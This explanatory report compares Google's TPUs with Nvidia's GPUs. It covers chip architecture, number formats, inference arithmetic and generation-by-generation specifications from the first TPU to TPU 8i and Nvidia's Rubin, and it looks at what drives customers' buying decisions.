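# Google's TPUs compared with Nvidia's GPUs, and which of them customers buy

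## What TPUs and GPUs are and how customers get them

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs to train and run neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI. A graphics processing unit (GPU) was originally a chip for drawing images on a screen, and Nvidia now sells data-centre versions for the same work as the TPU. Both are accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than an ordinary processor.

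For years companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud, while Nvidia sold its GPUs to almost anyone. In 2026 Google also began selling TPUs for other companies' data centres, so it now competes directly with Nvidia for a very large market. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre products was $89.0 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026).

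### The arithmetic of neural networks

A language model processes text as tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. The computer represents each token as a long list of numbers and sends that list through the layers of the network. In each layer, it multiplies the list by a large table of weights, numbers the model learned in training. It computes each number of the output by multiplying every number in the list by a weight and adding up the products.

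Mathematicians call such a table a matrix. When many tokens go through a layer together, their lists also form a matrix, so the layer multiplies one matrix by another. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with lighter operations in between. Peake estimates that training a leading model takes about 10²⁵ steps of multiplying and adding.

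An ordinary processor (CPU) handles this badly. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that a CPU repeatedly fetches values from memory, does a calculation and stores the result, and that memory is slow compared with calculation. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. In a TPU, each unit passes its result directly to the next, so the chip does not have to access memory in the middle of a matrix multiplication. This specialisation makes TPUs less flexible than GPUs, which also render graphics and run scientific simulations, jobs that TPUs do poorly.

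The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. How many weights fit there depends on the number format. FP8 uses 8 bits, or one byte, for each number, and FP4 uses half that. A chip with circuits for FP4 can also do more operations per second in that format, although the coarser rounding can make a model less accurate. According to Peake's chronology, Nvidia introduced FP8 with its Hopper chips in 2022 and FP4 with Blackwell in 2024. Lockwood notes in *LLM inferencing* that operators often convert a finished model to a less precise format before using it, because this saves memory and arithmetic.

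### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs batches of text through the network, measures how wrong the predictions are, then works backwards through the layers to adjust the weights. Thousands of tokens pass through the same weights at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory.

Inference means using the finished model to answer requests, and it has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in a single pass, much as in training. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so for every new token the chip has to read all the weights again, along with the "KV cache", a store of intermediate results for the text so far.

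imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute, boils the difference down to one ratio: how many operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. The ratio is high in prefill and very low in decode. Engineers call a job compute-bound when the arithmetic units are the bottleneck, and memory-bound when those units sit waiting for data, as SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* defines the terms. Prefill is usually compute-bound and decode is usually memory-bound.

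In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn works through the example of a model with 69 billion one-byte weights, running on hardware that can perform 3,958 trillion operations and read 6.7 trillion bytes each second.

- Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 2 × 1,024 × 69 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per weight and token), plus a small amount for attention, the step that relates tokens to each other. At full speed this takes 36.6 milliseconds.
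- Writing one token for each of the users that the hardware is serving at that moment means fetching 69.3 gigabytes of weights, plus 16.1 gigabytes of cache for all those users together. This takes 12.75 milliseconds.

A user who had the hardware to themselves would not wait much less, because fetching the weights alone takes about 10.3 milliseconds. That is roughly 290 times as long as the hardware takes to process one token of the prompt. All these times assume that the hardware reaches its theoretical peak, so a real system would be slower. Number formats matter so much for inference because smaller weights take less time to fetch. Storing the weights in FP4 would halve their size, and each decode step would take about 7.6 milliseconds if the cache stayed the same size.

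Operators partly avoid this by batching, or serving many users together, as in Finn's example. One pass over the weights then produces a token for every user in the batch. On Finn's hardware, about 295 tokens have to go through the weights together before arithmetic becomes the limit. But every user has a separate cache, as imec points out, and with many users or long conversations the chip spends more of its time reading caches. Each step then takes longer, so a bigger batch raises the chip's total output but usually lowers its interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives.

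A chip therefore has no single inference speed. According to Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, arithmetic speed largely determines how long users wait for the first token, and memory bandwidth largely determines how fast the rest follow. A law firm that feeds in long contracts and wants one-line answers mostly needs fast prefill, while a programmer who asks for a thousand lines of code from a short description mostly needs fast decode.

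The rule is a simplification. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia list memory capacity and the time chips spend synchronising with each other as basic limits, alongside bandwidth. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) criticises earlier research for treating the split between the two stages as fixed, when it is complicated by newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

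### From advertised speed to cost

Sellers advertise a chip's peak speed, but real workloads never reach it. The share of the peak that they do reach is called utilisation. In *TPUv7*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs, with large differences between workloads. They attribute much of this shortfall to software. Differences in utilisation can easily reverse a ranking based on peak speed. For example, a chip with a peak of 1,000 units that runs at 30% does less work than one with a peak of 700 that runs at 50%.

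Purchase price is also an incomplete measure. Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full hourly cost of running a chip, including the chip itself, the network, the building, electricity and finance. Dividing this by the useful work the chip does in an hour gives the cost per unit of work, which is what buyers ultimately care about. This is hard to know in advance because utilisation depends on the buyer's own models and engineers.

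### Two different businesses

Nvidia designs chips and complete systems built around them, and relies on outside customers to buy nearly all of them. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia said that all major cloud providers, AI model makers and enterprises use its platforms, and that more than half of its engineers work on software. In a results announcement (Nvidia, 2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the product "the only platform that runs in every cloud".

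Google Cloud is one of those clouds, and Nvidia named it among the first companies that would deploy its Vera Rubin systems. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent, Alphabet, called Nvidia's GPUs "a core part of our AI accelerator portfolio" on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Google is therefore both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia, and it earns rent from customers who choose either chip.

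Google developed the TPU to meet its own needs. According to Patel and colleagues, it realised in 2013 that using AI at scale would require doubling its number of data centres, and it put its first TPUs into production in 2016. Broadcom, an American chip company, co-designs the chips and earns a high margin on them. The two companies extended their arrangement in April 2026. According to a Broadcom filing, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and will supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026).

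Google uses TPUs to train and run Gemini, its family of AI models, and for other products such as Search. It has also rented them to cloud customers since 2018, but Patel and colleagues judge that it never fully commercialised them in those years and used them mostly for internal work. On the April 2026 call, Pichai said Google would begin to deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers" in their own data centres. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected a small part of the revenue from those agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

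Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in October that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, who start out in Google's cloud. He also said that sales of TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to the quarter's growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). These buyers get a whole system, with networking, compilers and other software, rather than just chips. A joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone gives Google another way to reach customers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

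Google and Nvidia treat outside customers differently when chips are short. A TPU customer competes for chips to some extent with Google itself, which can also use them to make money from advertising or Gemini subscriptions. In April, Pichai told an analyst that when he divides up scarce capacity, he starts with what Google DeepMind, the company's research lab, needs to develop its models. He added that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

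### Google's own use as evidence

Google's own use of TPUs shows that the chips can handle the hardest jobs. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Patel and colleagues regard the initial training of a leading model as the most difficult task in AI hardware.

Google's own use of TPUs is weak evidence that an outside company with a free choice would pick them, because Google is not a typical customer. Its TPU teams gave priority to the features and workloads that other Google employees asked for and, according to Patel and colleagues, did not care much about anyone else's. Until 2023 the main workload was the recommendation systems behind Search and advertising, and Google designed its chips to suit them. These systems need less arithmetic per byte of data than language models do. Google's engineers also have excellent internal tools that outside customers do not get. Patel and colleagues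 think this matters mainly for small customers, since a large AI lab can hire compiler experts and write its own low-level code.

Google also pays less for TPUs than its customers do. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, cost Google about 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200. It estimated that outside customers, who also pay Google's margin, saved up to about 30%. Both percentages come from the firm's cost model, and the second reflects what it believed Anthropic, an unusually large customer, was paying, so a smaller company would probably save less.

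Kurian made a related argument in September 2026, when he said that Google's own chips pay for themselves in half the time that GPUs take. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*, presented this as a better return on investment for TPUs. That return goes to Google, which could be recovering its money quickly either because the chips cost it little or because it charges customers a lot to use them, and the difference matters to customers.

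Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* recommends TPUs for models that consist mostly of matrix computations and train for weeks or months. It recommends GPUs over its own TPUs for models with many custom operations that must run at least partly on a CPU. It also lists work that does not suit TPUs, including programs that branch often or need high-precision arithmetic.

Nvidia's sales are also hard to interpret, because before 2026 a company that wanted accelerators in its own building generally could not buy TPUs. Its purchase of GPUs is therefore weak evidence that it preferred them.

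A buyer who can now make that comparison mainly weighs speed, power, price and software. The relevant speed is the chip's speed on the buyer's own mix of training, prefill and decode, at the response time its users will accept. Power matters because many sites have a fixed supply of electricity, so a chip that does more work per watt lets the owner sell more computing from the same building. Price means the cost per unit of useful work, after any discount. Software determines how much code engineers must rewrite and how close they get to the chip's peak performance.

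The fifth is supply, which can override the others. In February 2026, Huang told investors that computing capacity and revenue are now essentially the same thing for cloud companies (Fortune, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company with customers waiting may well prefer to buy an expensive chip this quarter than wait until next year for a cheaper one.

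## The generations compared, from the first TPU to TPU 8i and Nvidia's Rubin

Google has designed eight generations of TPU in about a decade. For most of that time, TPUs had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best chips. Ironwood, the seventh generation, nearly closed the gap in November 2025. A year later the gap had widened again, because several clouds were renting out Nvidia's new Rubin chip while Google still described its eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon".

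### From the first TPU to Trillium

Google built the first TPU for its own services, such as voice recognition and translation, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* by Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure. That chip could only run trained models. TPU v2 added training in 2017. Patel and colleagues note that Google was already linking its chips within and across racks at that time. TPU v3 added liquid cooling in 2018. Nvidia's main data-centre chip in those years was the V100.

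Google launched TPU v4 in 2022, two years after Nvidia's A100 and in the same year as the H100. According to Google figures reported by Wccftech, v4 had a peak of 275 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) and 32 GB of HBM. TPU v5p reached 459 teraFLOPS and 95 GB a year later. Both peaks are for 16-bit arithmetic, at which the H100 was about twice as fast as v5p. Google also made a smaller fifth-generation chip, v5e, with 197 teraFLOPS and 16 GB. According to StorageReview, the "e" models were for efficiency and inference, while the "p" models were for training large models.

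Patel and colleagues give three reasons for the low peaks. Older TPUs focused on recommendation systems. Google also gives up some speed for reliability, because chips that run at their limits fail more often. Finally, Nvidia has to win customers, so it calculates its peaks from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if only for moments. Google was mostly its own customer and had less to gain from marketing a high peak. The specifications therefore overstated the gap in useful speed.

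Trillium (TPU v6e) followed in 2024. Google quadrupled the size of the matrix multiplication units, and peak performance doubled to 918 teraFLOPS. Patel and colleagues write that this came very close to the H100, but two years later.

That comparison only holds for 16-bit numbers. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 918 teraFLOPS for Trillium in FP8, the same as in 16-bit, whereas an H100 is twice as fast in FP8. Trillium also had only 32 GB of memory, a third as much as v5p, so the model in Finn's example, with 69 billion one-byte weights, would need three Trillium chips just to hold them. Patel and colleagues call the chip painful for novices, but unbeatable value for engineers who know how to split a model across many chips.

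### Ironwood against Blackwell

Ironwood has about five times Trillium's peak FP8 performance, six times its memory and four and a half times its memory bandwidth. Google made it generally available in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). Patel and colleagues put this one year after Blackwell, so the lag had halved since Trillium. They attribute part of the improvement to Google now announcing a TPU as production ramps up, instead of waiting until it is already deploying the next one. The lag in design may therefore have shrunk by less than half.

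Nvidia often publishes two peak speeds for the same format. The dense peak is for ordinary matrix multiplication. The sparse peak is for matrices in which two of every four numbers are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. Nvidia introduced this feature years ago for a model's weights. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody used it, because engineers had to remove half the weights and retrain the model. Google publishes one peak per format, and the fair comparison is with Nvidia's dense peak.

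Nvidia's datasheets for its DGX servers give totals for eight GPUs. Nvidia (2026) lists 72 petaFLOPS of FP8 with sparsity and 36 without for the DGX B200, so each chip has a dense FP8 peak of 4.5 petaFLOPS (4,500 teraFLOPS). Nvidia (2025) lists the same FP8 speed for the DGX B300, but a dense FP4 speed that is 50% higher. The table gives the figures per chip.

| Chip | Available to customers | FP8, dense (petaFLOPS) | FP4, dense (petaFLOPS) | FP4, sparse (petaFLOPS) | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Largest scale-up group (chips) |
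|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 Ironwood | November 2025 | 4.6 | no FP4 | no FP4 | 192 | 7.4 | 9,216 |
| Nvidia B200 | around the end of 2024 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 180 | 8 | 72 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 | 268 | 8 | 72 |
| TPU 8t | coming soon | about 6.3 | 12.6 | not stated | 216 | 6.5 | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | coming soon | about 5 | 10.1 | not stated | 288 | 8.6 | 1,152 |
| Nvidia Rubin | October 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 | 288 | 22 | 72 |

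Some entries need a comment:

- Nvidia rates the Blackwell chips in its 72-GPU racks higher than those in its eight-GPU servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* gives the higher ratings, with dense peaks of 5 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 10 in FP4 for the B200, and 15 in FP4 for the B300.
- The B300's memory is the usable amount, from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Its nominal size is 288 GB.
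- The FP8 peaks of the eighth-generation TPUs are half of their FP4 peaks. Google says that FP4 doubles the speed of matrix multiplication on the 8t, and the 8i figure assumes that the same is true there.
- The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's page on its HGX platform, which marks them as preliminary.
- For the scale-up group, 72 is the number of GPUs in one NVL72 rack. Tom's Hardware gives 576 as the limit for current Nvidia GPUs in a single NVLink deployment. Google's documentation lists common Ironwood configurations only up to 2,048 chips, although the network can connect 9,216.

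Ironwood's FP8 throughput is 2.5% higher than that of the B200 in an eight-GPU server and about 8% lower than that of the GB200, Nvidia's rack version. Its memory bandwidth is also about 8% lower than the B200's. These figures fit Patel and colleagues' estimate that Ironwood falls roughly 10% short of the GB200. Differences in utilisation can easily outweigh gaps this small. Ironwood has about as much memory as the B200, but the B300 has 50% more by nominal size, so it can hold larger models or serve more users at once.

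### Why the lack of FP4 matters

Ironwood has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic. A B200 can double its dense speed by switching from FP8 to FP4, and a B300 can triple it. The B300 and Ironwood are almost equal in FP8, but if a model stays accurate enough in FP4, the B300 has nearly three times Ironwood's usable peak.

Operators can partly make up for Ironwood's lack of FP4 arithmetic by storing a model's weights in four bits and converting them to FP8 just before the multiplication. This gives them most of the benefit of FP4 in decode with small batches. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic, so it helps much less with long prompts and large batches. A company that mostly summarises long documents would therefore benefit more from FP4 arithmetic than one that runs a chatbot for a small number of users who need fast responses.

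Nvidia also moved to smaller number formats sooner than Google. According to xpu.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?*, when Google unveiled Ironwood, Nvidia already recommended FP8 for training and FP4 for inference, while Google was just introducing FP8 and recommending it for inference.

FP4 also complicates public comparisons. SemiAnalysis' current benchmark comparison uses FP8 for both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to its *TPUv7 Ironwood*. That is fair to customers who need FP8, but it leaves out FP4, the fastest mode of Nvidia's chips.

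Nvidia has since gone below four bits. Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit code, look up the corresponding FP8 value in a small table and multiply with that. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. The new format shrinks the weights from about 1,488 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,094 GB, so they fit on four Rubin chips instead of six. How accurate the model remains depends on how well the tables match its weights.

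### Was Nvidia a generation ahead in November 2025?

In November 2025, after a run of good news for TPUs, Nvidia said publicly that it was a generation ahead of the industry. Patel and colleagues read this as an attempt to calm people down.

The claim was mostly an exaggeration for the chips then on sale. Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, so its generations last about two years. Ironwood arrived one year after Blackwell, or half a generation, and roughly matched the B200 in FP8, memory size and bandwidth. It could also work in far larger scale-up groups. The claim was much stronger for FP4, because Nvidia had been selling chips that supported it for about a year and Google did not yet offer it. The B300's larger memory was also an advantage, though a smaller one than a new generation usually brings.

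Nvidia's statement held up, however. By December 2026 customers could rent Rubin, but the newest TPU they could rent was still Ironwood. Rubin has 3.8 times Ironwood's dense peak in FP8 and three times its memory bandwidth. Rubin's dense peak in FP4 is 7.6 times Ironwood's highest peak in any format. These ratios are per chip and ignore price, so a customer can't judge from them alone which is the better buy.

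### Why Google split training from inference

Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that the two jobs now need different infrastructure, although either chip can do both. Google had made a similar split before, selling v5p for training and v5e for cheaper inference. But v5e was a much smaller chip than v5p, whereas the 8i has more memory than the 8t.

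The 8t has a higher arithmetic peak than the 8i but 24% less memory bandwidth, and 12% less than Ironwood. At its peak, the 8t can do about 1,930 FP4 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 1,170 for the 8i. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a training chip, because training depends less on bandwidth than inference does.

The 8i is meant for decode. It has 384 MB of very fast on-chip memory, three times as much as the 8t. Gupta and Mugazambi say this lets it keep a larger KV cache on the chip instead of fetching it from HBM. But one chip can hold only a small part of a busy system's cache. The 16.1 GB cache in Finn's example would fill the on-chip memory of 42 chips.

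Google also changed the circuits next to the matrix units. The 8t keeps the SparseCore, which handles the irregular memory lookups that recommendation systems need. In the 8i, Google replaced it with a circuit that combines partial results from different cores, a step repeated many times for each token a model generates. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, this cuts the on-chip delay of such steps to a fifth. The 8i also uses a different network, with shorter paths between chips but a much smaller scale-up group. The shorter paths suit mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send a token to any other.

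Both chips support FP4, so Google has closed that gap. The new format also makes the generation look more impressive than it is. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that the 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood, but that figure compares a full group of 8t chips in FP4 (121 exaFLOPS) with a full group of Ironwoods in FP8 (42.5 exaFLOPS). A customer who stays with FP8 would get only about 1.4 times as much computing power from a full group of 8t chips as from a full group of Ironwoods.

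Nvidia has done something similar. At Rubin's launch it promised 50 petaFLOPS of FP4 for inference, five times as much as the GB200, according to Tom's Hardware. That compares Rubin's sparse peak with the GB200's dense peak of 10 petaFLOPS. Rubin's dense peak is 3.5 times the GB200's. The sparse figure may eventually be more meaningful than it was on older chips, because Rubin can zero out intermediate results while the model runs, without retraining. Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

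### What 8tx and 8i Max are for

Google added two more systems in November 2026, both based on the chips it had announced in April.

TPU 8tx is for confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a customer's data while the chip is processing it, so that other users of the machine, and ideally the cloud company itself, cannot read it. A bank might use it to run a model on customer records, or an AI company might use it to run its model on someone else's premises without exposing the weights. Google aims it at governments and regulated businesses, and also recommends it for small-scale training. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but with the 8i's type of network and an AMD EPYC host processor instead of Google's own Axion. The article does not give a reason for the switch to EPYC,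 but a likely one is that EPYC processors already have features for encrypting the memory of virtual machines.

TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. Google says this doubles the arithmetic throughput, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth, and fits twice as much silicon into the same rack. It is designed for work with very long contexts, such as an agent that keeps a whole codebase and hours of its own notes in its context. The KV cache then becomes very large, so the extra bandwidth matters a lot.

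Google has not published detailed specifications for either system. Tom's Hardware doubles the 8i's numbers to estimate about 20.2 petaFLOPS of FP4 and 17.2 TB/s for the 8i Max. It compares these with Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS and 22 TB/s and concludes that the gap in computing power is closing. Rubin's dense peak of 35 petaFLOPS is a better comparison. The two-chip 8i Max would reach 58% of that figure and 78% of Rubin's bandwidth, which is much closer to Rubin than a single 8i comes.

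### Rubin and the eighth generation

A single Rubin chip is far ahead of either April chip. Its dense FP4 peak is 2.8 times the 8t's and 3.5 times the 8i's, and its memory bandwidth is 3.4 times the 8t's and 2.6 times the 8i's. Rubin's newer memory is part of the reason. It uses HBM4, while the new TPUs use HBM3E, according to heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

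On these numbers the 8i looks much more like a B300 than a Rubin. It has the same nominal memory as the B300, slightly more bandwidth and about three quarters of the dense FP4 throughput. Google's advantage is that 9,600 of its training chips can share one scale-up network. Tom's Hardware points out that single Nvidia GPUs are faster than the 8t, but that nobody trains a leading model on one chip.

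Customers can also get Rubin sooner. Nvidia launched it in January 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year. By July, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026), but Ibarra and colleagues still described the systems as in an early stage of preparation. Shipments began soon afterwards, and Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion worth in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. CoreWeave had made Rubin available in its cloud by 1 October, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026).

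Amazon's AWS made Vera Rubin generally available on 1 December. Nvidia's Buck (2026) writes in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that the new AWS systems have 2.3 times the GPU computing power of their GB300 predecessors, and that the smaller version has 2.6 times that of the B300. Both numbers match the ratios of the chips' dense FP4 peaks, which is another reason to use 35 petaFLOPS for Rubin and not 50.

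In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed the 8t, 8i, 8tx and 8i Max as "coming soon" and only Ironwood and Trillium as generally available. Google Cloud may have offered Rubin before its own new TPUs. It planned to open its Rubin service in Europe that month, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026).

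In April, heise reported that the first eighth-generation systems should be operational before the end of 2026. If customers get access soon after that, the eighth generation will trail Rubin by only months, less than Ironwood trailed Blackwell. The difference in speed per chip will be much larger than it was between Ironwood and Blackwell.

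## How the two designs compute and how their chips are connected

A chip's useful speed falls short of its peak speed partly because of how Google and Nvidia lay out the hardware. A TPU does its arithmetic in a few very large grids, which waste capacity when a matrix doesn't fit them, while a GPU has many small units that can handle matrices of almost any size. Each TPU is linked directly only to its nearest neighbours, in a group of up to thousands of chips. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs through switches, so that each can reach any other in one step.

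### Inside a systolic array

A TPU multiplies matrices with a systolic array, a square grid of cells that each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google researchers, explains that the chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays while many tokens pass through. The activations, the numbers that represent the tokens, then enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right per cycle. Each cell multiplies the activation by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and sends the new sum down, until the finished sums come out at the bottom.

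For example, an array of two by two cells could have the weights 2 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The activations for one token are 5 and 6.

1. In the first cycle, the 5 enters the top left cell. The cell computes 5 × 2 = 10 and sends the 10 down.
2. In the second cycle, the 6 enters the bottom left cell, which computes 6 × 3 = 18, adds the 10 and puts out the first result, 28. The 5 has meanwhile moved to the top right cell, which computes 5 × 1 = 5 and sends it down.
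3. In the third cycle, the 6 reaches the bottom right cell, which computes 6 × 4 = 24, adds the 5 and puts out the second result, 29.

The next token follows one cycle behind, so the top left cell starts on it in the second cycle. Once the array is full, every cell works in every cycle.

This design lets the chip fetch each number once and use it many times. In a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each activation takes part in 256 multiplications as it moves across, so the array needs only 256 new activations per cycle to do 65,536 multiplications. The chip can also load the next set of weights while the array works on the current one, so the only unavoidable delay is at the start.

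Course material from Stanford shows that the first TPU already had a 256 × 256 array, which processed 8-bit integers. Google then used 128 × 128 arrays until it returned to 256 × 256 with Trillium in 2024, and Ironwood has the same size.

A GPU spreads matrix multiplication over many more units than a TPU does. According to Peake, Nvidia's V100 had 80 streaming multiprocessors and the A100 had 108, each with its own tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. A tensor core works on small tiles, and software cuts a large matrix into as many tiles as it needs. With small tiles, the chip uses each number fewer times before fetching it again, and the circuits that schedule thousands of threads take up space on the chip. In a TPU, a single control unit directs thousands of arithmetic units, which is efficient but makes it hard for different parts of the chip to do different things at once.

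### Padding, and which models it slows down

A systolic array is efficient only if the matrices fill it. When a matrix is narrower than the array, Google's compiler pads it with zeros, and the cells that hold zeros still run in every cycle but contribute nothing to the result.

This mostly affects attention. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with each earlier token's list, called a key. It uses the results to blend a third set of lists, called values. The model does this in several parallel "heads", and the length of each head's lists is called the head dimension.

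Comparing a query with a key means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If the head dimension is 128, these products fill only 128 of the array's 256 rows. In the blending step, the head dimension sets the number of outputs, so half of the columns are empty instead. Either way, at most 128/256 = 50% of the array's cells do useful work. With a head dimension of 64, the limit is 64/256 = 25%. The other dimension of these matrices is the number of tokens, which is usually in the thousands, more than enough to fill the array.

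*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) names several well-known models with this problem. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a head dimension of 128, so it hits the 50% limit. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a head dimension of 64 and hit the 25% limit. DeepSeek's version of attention compares lists of 192 numbers, which would fill 75% of the array. Mixture-of-experts models can have the same problem outside attention if their experts are narrow. On an H100 or B200, a head dimension of 64 is almost as efficient as 128.

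Real software stays below these limits. In *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), an attention program for Llama 3 8B on Ironwood reached 73% of the halved peak, or about 37% of the full one. When each token could attend only to earlier tokens, as in normal use, the program reached 63% of the halved peak, or about 32% of the full one. Even this required prompts of at least 8,000 tokens.

Because of the larger array, some customers therefore gain less from Trillium than they would expect from its specifications. Llama 3 has a head dimension of 128, which fits v5p's 128-wide array exactly, so v5p could use its full peak of 459 teraFLOPS for attention. Trillium has a peak of 918 teraFLOPS but can use at most half of that, or 459, for the same multiplications.

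How much a model slows down depends on how much of its arithmetic is attention. If attention is 10% of the arithmetic, as it might be with fairly short prompts, a 25% limit makes that part take four times as long and the whole job take 30% longer. If attention is half, as it can be with very long documents, the whole job takes 2.5 times as long. With a 50% limit, the two jobs take 10% and 50% longer.

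Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* explains that engineers can avoid some of the waste in gpt-oss-120B by writing custom code that fills the array with useful numbers, but that this takes expertise and still does not match GPU performance. Changing the head dimension would also avoid the waste, but the developer would have to retrain the model. Google Cloud concludes that gpt-oss is a poor test of what TPUs can do. That is a fair point about the hardware, but a company that runs gpt-oss on TPUs will still get the lower speed.

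An AI lab that trains its own models can avoid padding by choosing dimensions that fit the TPU. *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, part of the documentation for Google's MaxText training software, recommends head dimensions in multiples of 256 for Trillium and Ironwood. Padding is therefore a much bigger problem for companies that serve other developers' open models, most of which were designed for GPUs, than for a lab like Anthropic.

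Padding also takes up memory. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case in which half of each KV cache block was padding. Google's engineers rearranged the data, which doubled the usable cache and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests.

GPUs also fall short of their peak matrix speed in attention, but for a different reason. Between the two multiplications, the chip has to compute an exponential for every pair of tokens, which it does on separate circuits. *Attn-QAT* (2026) notes that the B200 multiplies matrices roughly twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials at the same speed. The paper found that the exponentials prevented most of the large speedup expected from doing attention in FP4. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the newest attention software for Blackwell gets around this by approximating exponentials with polynomials. The TPU's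 disadvantage in attention is therefore probably smaller than the 50% and 25% limits suggest.

### When memory is the bottleneck

Full arrays don't help if data arrives too slowly. Engineers estimate when this happens with the roofline model, which takes a chip's attainable speed to be the lower of its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program does per byte it fetches. The two are equal at the "ridge point", the number of operations per byte given by dividing peak arithmetic speed by bandwidth. If a program does fewer operations per byte than that, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

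For Ironwood in FP8, the ridge point is 4,614 trillion operations per second divided by 7.38 trillion bytes per second, or 625 operations per byte. For the B200, it is 4,500 / 8 = 563. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so an operator can also use the ridge point to calculate how many tokens must be processed together before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

| Chip and number format | Peak (teraFLOPS) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Tokens needed per pass |
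|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, 16-bit | 2,307 | 313 | 313 |
| Ironwood, FP8 | 4,614 | 625 | 313 |
| Ironwood, 4-bit weights with FP8 arithmetic | 4,614 | 625 | 156 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 281 | 281 |
| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 563 | 281 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 1,125 | 281 |

Halving the size of the weights on the B200 doubles both its peak arithmetic rate and the arithmetic done per byte read, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at the same number of tokens processed together. On Ironwood, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights reduces the data read but doesn't raise the peak rate, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at half as many tokens.

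The two chips are very similar by this measure. Prefill with a 1,000-token prompt and ordinary training are compute-bound on both. Decode for 50 users is memory-bound on both and can use at most 16% of Ironwood's peak compute and 18% of the B200's, before counting the KV cache.

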